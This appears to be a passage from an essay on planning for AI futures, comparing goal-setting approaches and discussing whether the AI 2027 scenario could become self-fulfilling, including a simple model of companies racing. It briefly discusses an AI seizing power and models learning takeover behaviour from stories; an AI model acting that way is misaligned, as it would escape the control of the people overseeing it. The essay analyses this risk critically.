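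The 2026 survey of positive visions on the Effective Altruism Forum separates visions that name an end state from those, such as viatopia, that describe conditions for making good choices later. According to the survey, the second kind is safer if people don't yet know what to aim for. But both kinds tend to skip the transition, so they don't explain, for instance, what would prevent a last scramble for power before abundance arrives. Planners have the most influence over this period, so anyone who proposes a viatopia should also write a scenario of the ten years before it.

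The survey also suggests developing better tools for forecasting, negotiation and coordination, which would help with nearly all of the visions, so planners wouldn't have to choose between them. The same reasoning favoured automatic payments in the table, though the table compared possible futures rather than goals.

However, planners who choose a direction without describing the society they want can miss conflicts between their goals. Suppose a society scores 3 out of 10 for security against dangerous AI and 3 out of 10 for people's freedom to use AI, and can reach any pair of scores that adds up to 10 or less. It can increase both until they add up to 10, for example at 5 and 5. After that, any gain in security requires giving up some freedom, and someone has to decide how much.

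Viatopia's aims of keeping risk very low and keeping many futures open could conflict. For example, the residents of a town in 2050 might reject the world's safety rules and want to build their own superintelligence. Stopping them would close off one possible future, but letting them proceed would raise the risk to everyone else. A planner could list both aims for years without noticing this conflict, whereas a writer describing the town has to decide whether the authorities stop the residents.

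Supporters of steering by direction can reply that society today is far from the point where such goals conflict, so it can make progress on several of them now and settle the hard choices when it knows more. This is reasonable as long as the early steps don't settle those choices by accident. For example, a government that builds a worldwide monitoring system for security may later find that nobody with access is willing to take it down.

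### Can a scenario help to cause what it describes?

A famous scenario can change how companies and voters behave, and perhaps how AI systems do too. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Sun asked Kokotajlo about the charge that *AI 2027* could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Models are trained on text from the internet, so they might learn from stories about AI taking over that this is how AI behaves. People in technology companies also sometimes build things they have seen in dystopian fiction.

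Kokotajlo isn't very worried about stories in the training data. If an AI would seize power because its developers failed to remove one, he thinks they understood the AI so little that something else would probably have gone wrong. He compares the story to raccoons living in a rocket's machinery. Engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. He is right that removing the story wouldn't make such an AI safe, but the story might still make it more dangerous, and companies may go on deploying systems they don't fully understand.

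He takes the effect on companies more seriously. They could use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster, or cite the Chinese competitor in its scenario as a reason to neglect safety. He argues that they would find other excuses for what they already wanted to do, and that people need to know about the danger to avoid it.

Whether this defence works depends on why companies race. Suppose each of two companies gets 10 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races. Slowing down is worth 10 times the probability that the other company also slows down, so it is the better choice when that probability is above 60 per cent. If each company puts the probability at 70 per cent, both slow down. A scenario in which everyone races might lower their estimates to 50 per cent, and then both would race because each was less confident that the other would slow down.

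The same scenario could also convince the companies that racing is more dangerous than they thought. If this reduced the value of racing from 6 to 4, each would need only a 40 per cent chance that the other would slow down, so both would slow down even if they put that chance at 50 per cent. If racing were worth more than 10 whatever the other company did, changing their expectations would make no difference. Kokotajlo's defence depends on companies being close to this last case. Nobody has measured which case is closest to reality, but writers can reduce the danger by showing both the race and what would make a competitor's restraint believable.

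Sun also reports the criticism that *AI 2027* obscures people's power to change events and uses its writers' credentials to make doom look inevitable. Kokotajlo answers that the story is one of many possible paths, and that he hopes readers will recognise the dangers and steer away from them. The scenario does include a choice, since its endings diverge when a small committee decides whether to keep using an AI it may not be able to trust. But a reader outside that committee, such as a nurse or a city councillor, learns much more about what might happen to her than about what she could do.

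Analyses of forces can hide choices more thoroughly than scenarios do, because they attribute outcomes to forces such as competition rather than to people who could choose differently. Barnett and colleagues' claim that the future of AI is already written leaves readers less to decide than *AI 2027* does. Either kind of work could reduce this problem by naming the decisions that would change the outcome, who could make them, and the last date on which each would still matter.

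### Matching the method to the decision

Scenarios are most useful for contingency planning, where the order of events matters. If an AI company reports that thieves have copied its most dangerous model, officials need to know who can shut down a data centre, which minister to call and how soon to warn other countries. An analysis of why countries steal technology would not help them respond. Even an unlikely scenario can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act.

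Writing scenarios doesn't have to take as long as *AI 2027* did. Kokotajlo describes sessions where people write a scenario in three hours and spend another hour reading each other's. They can then look for the point where their stories diverge. Twenty officials could do this in a total of 80 working hours, and a ministry could repeat it every year with different people and different threats.

An analysis of forces is more useful for choosing an institution, because the institution has to outlast the people and events in any one scenario. For example, a national fund could own shares in AI companies and pay citizens from the profits. Before debating the fund's exact size, legislators should ask who could stop the payments, who would gain from stopping them, and whether citizens could still resist if the government no longer needed their taxes. They could then write two short scenarios, one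 in which the government wants the fund to succeed and one in which it wants to take the fund's money. If the fund works only in the first scenario, it needs different rules.

Planners setting long-term aims have to allow for changes in what people value. In 1926 few governments would have thought to protect personal data or the rights of gay couples, and a constitution that perfectly realised their picture of a good society would have burdened their grandchildren. Conditions such as falling risk and the ability to correct mistakes are safer goals over such periods. Planners should still occasionally describe an ordinary week under those conditions, including a week in the life of somebody who disagrees with the plan, since that person is most likely to discover that two of its goals conflict.
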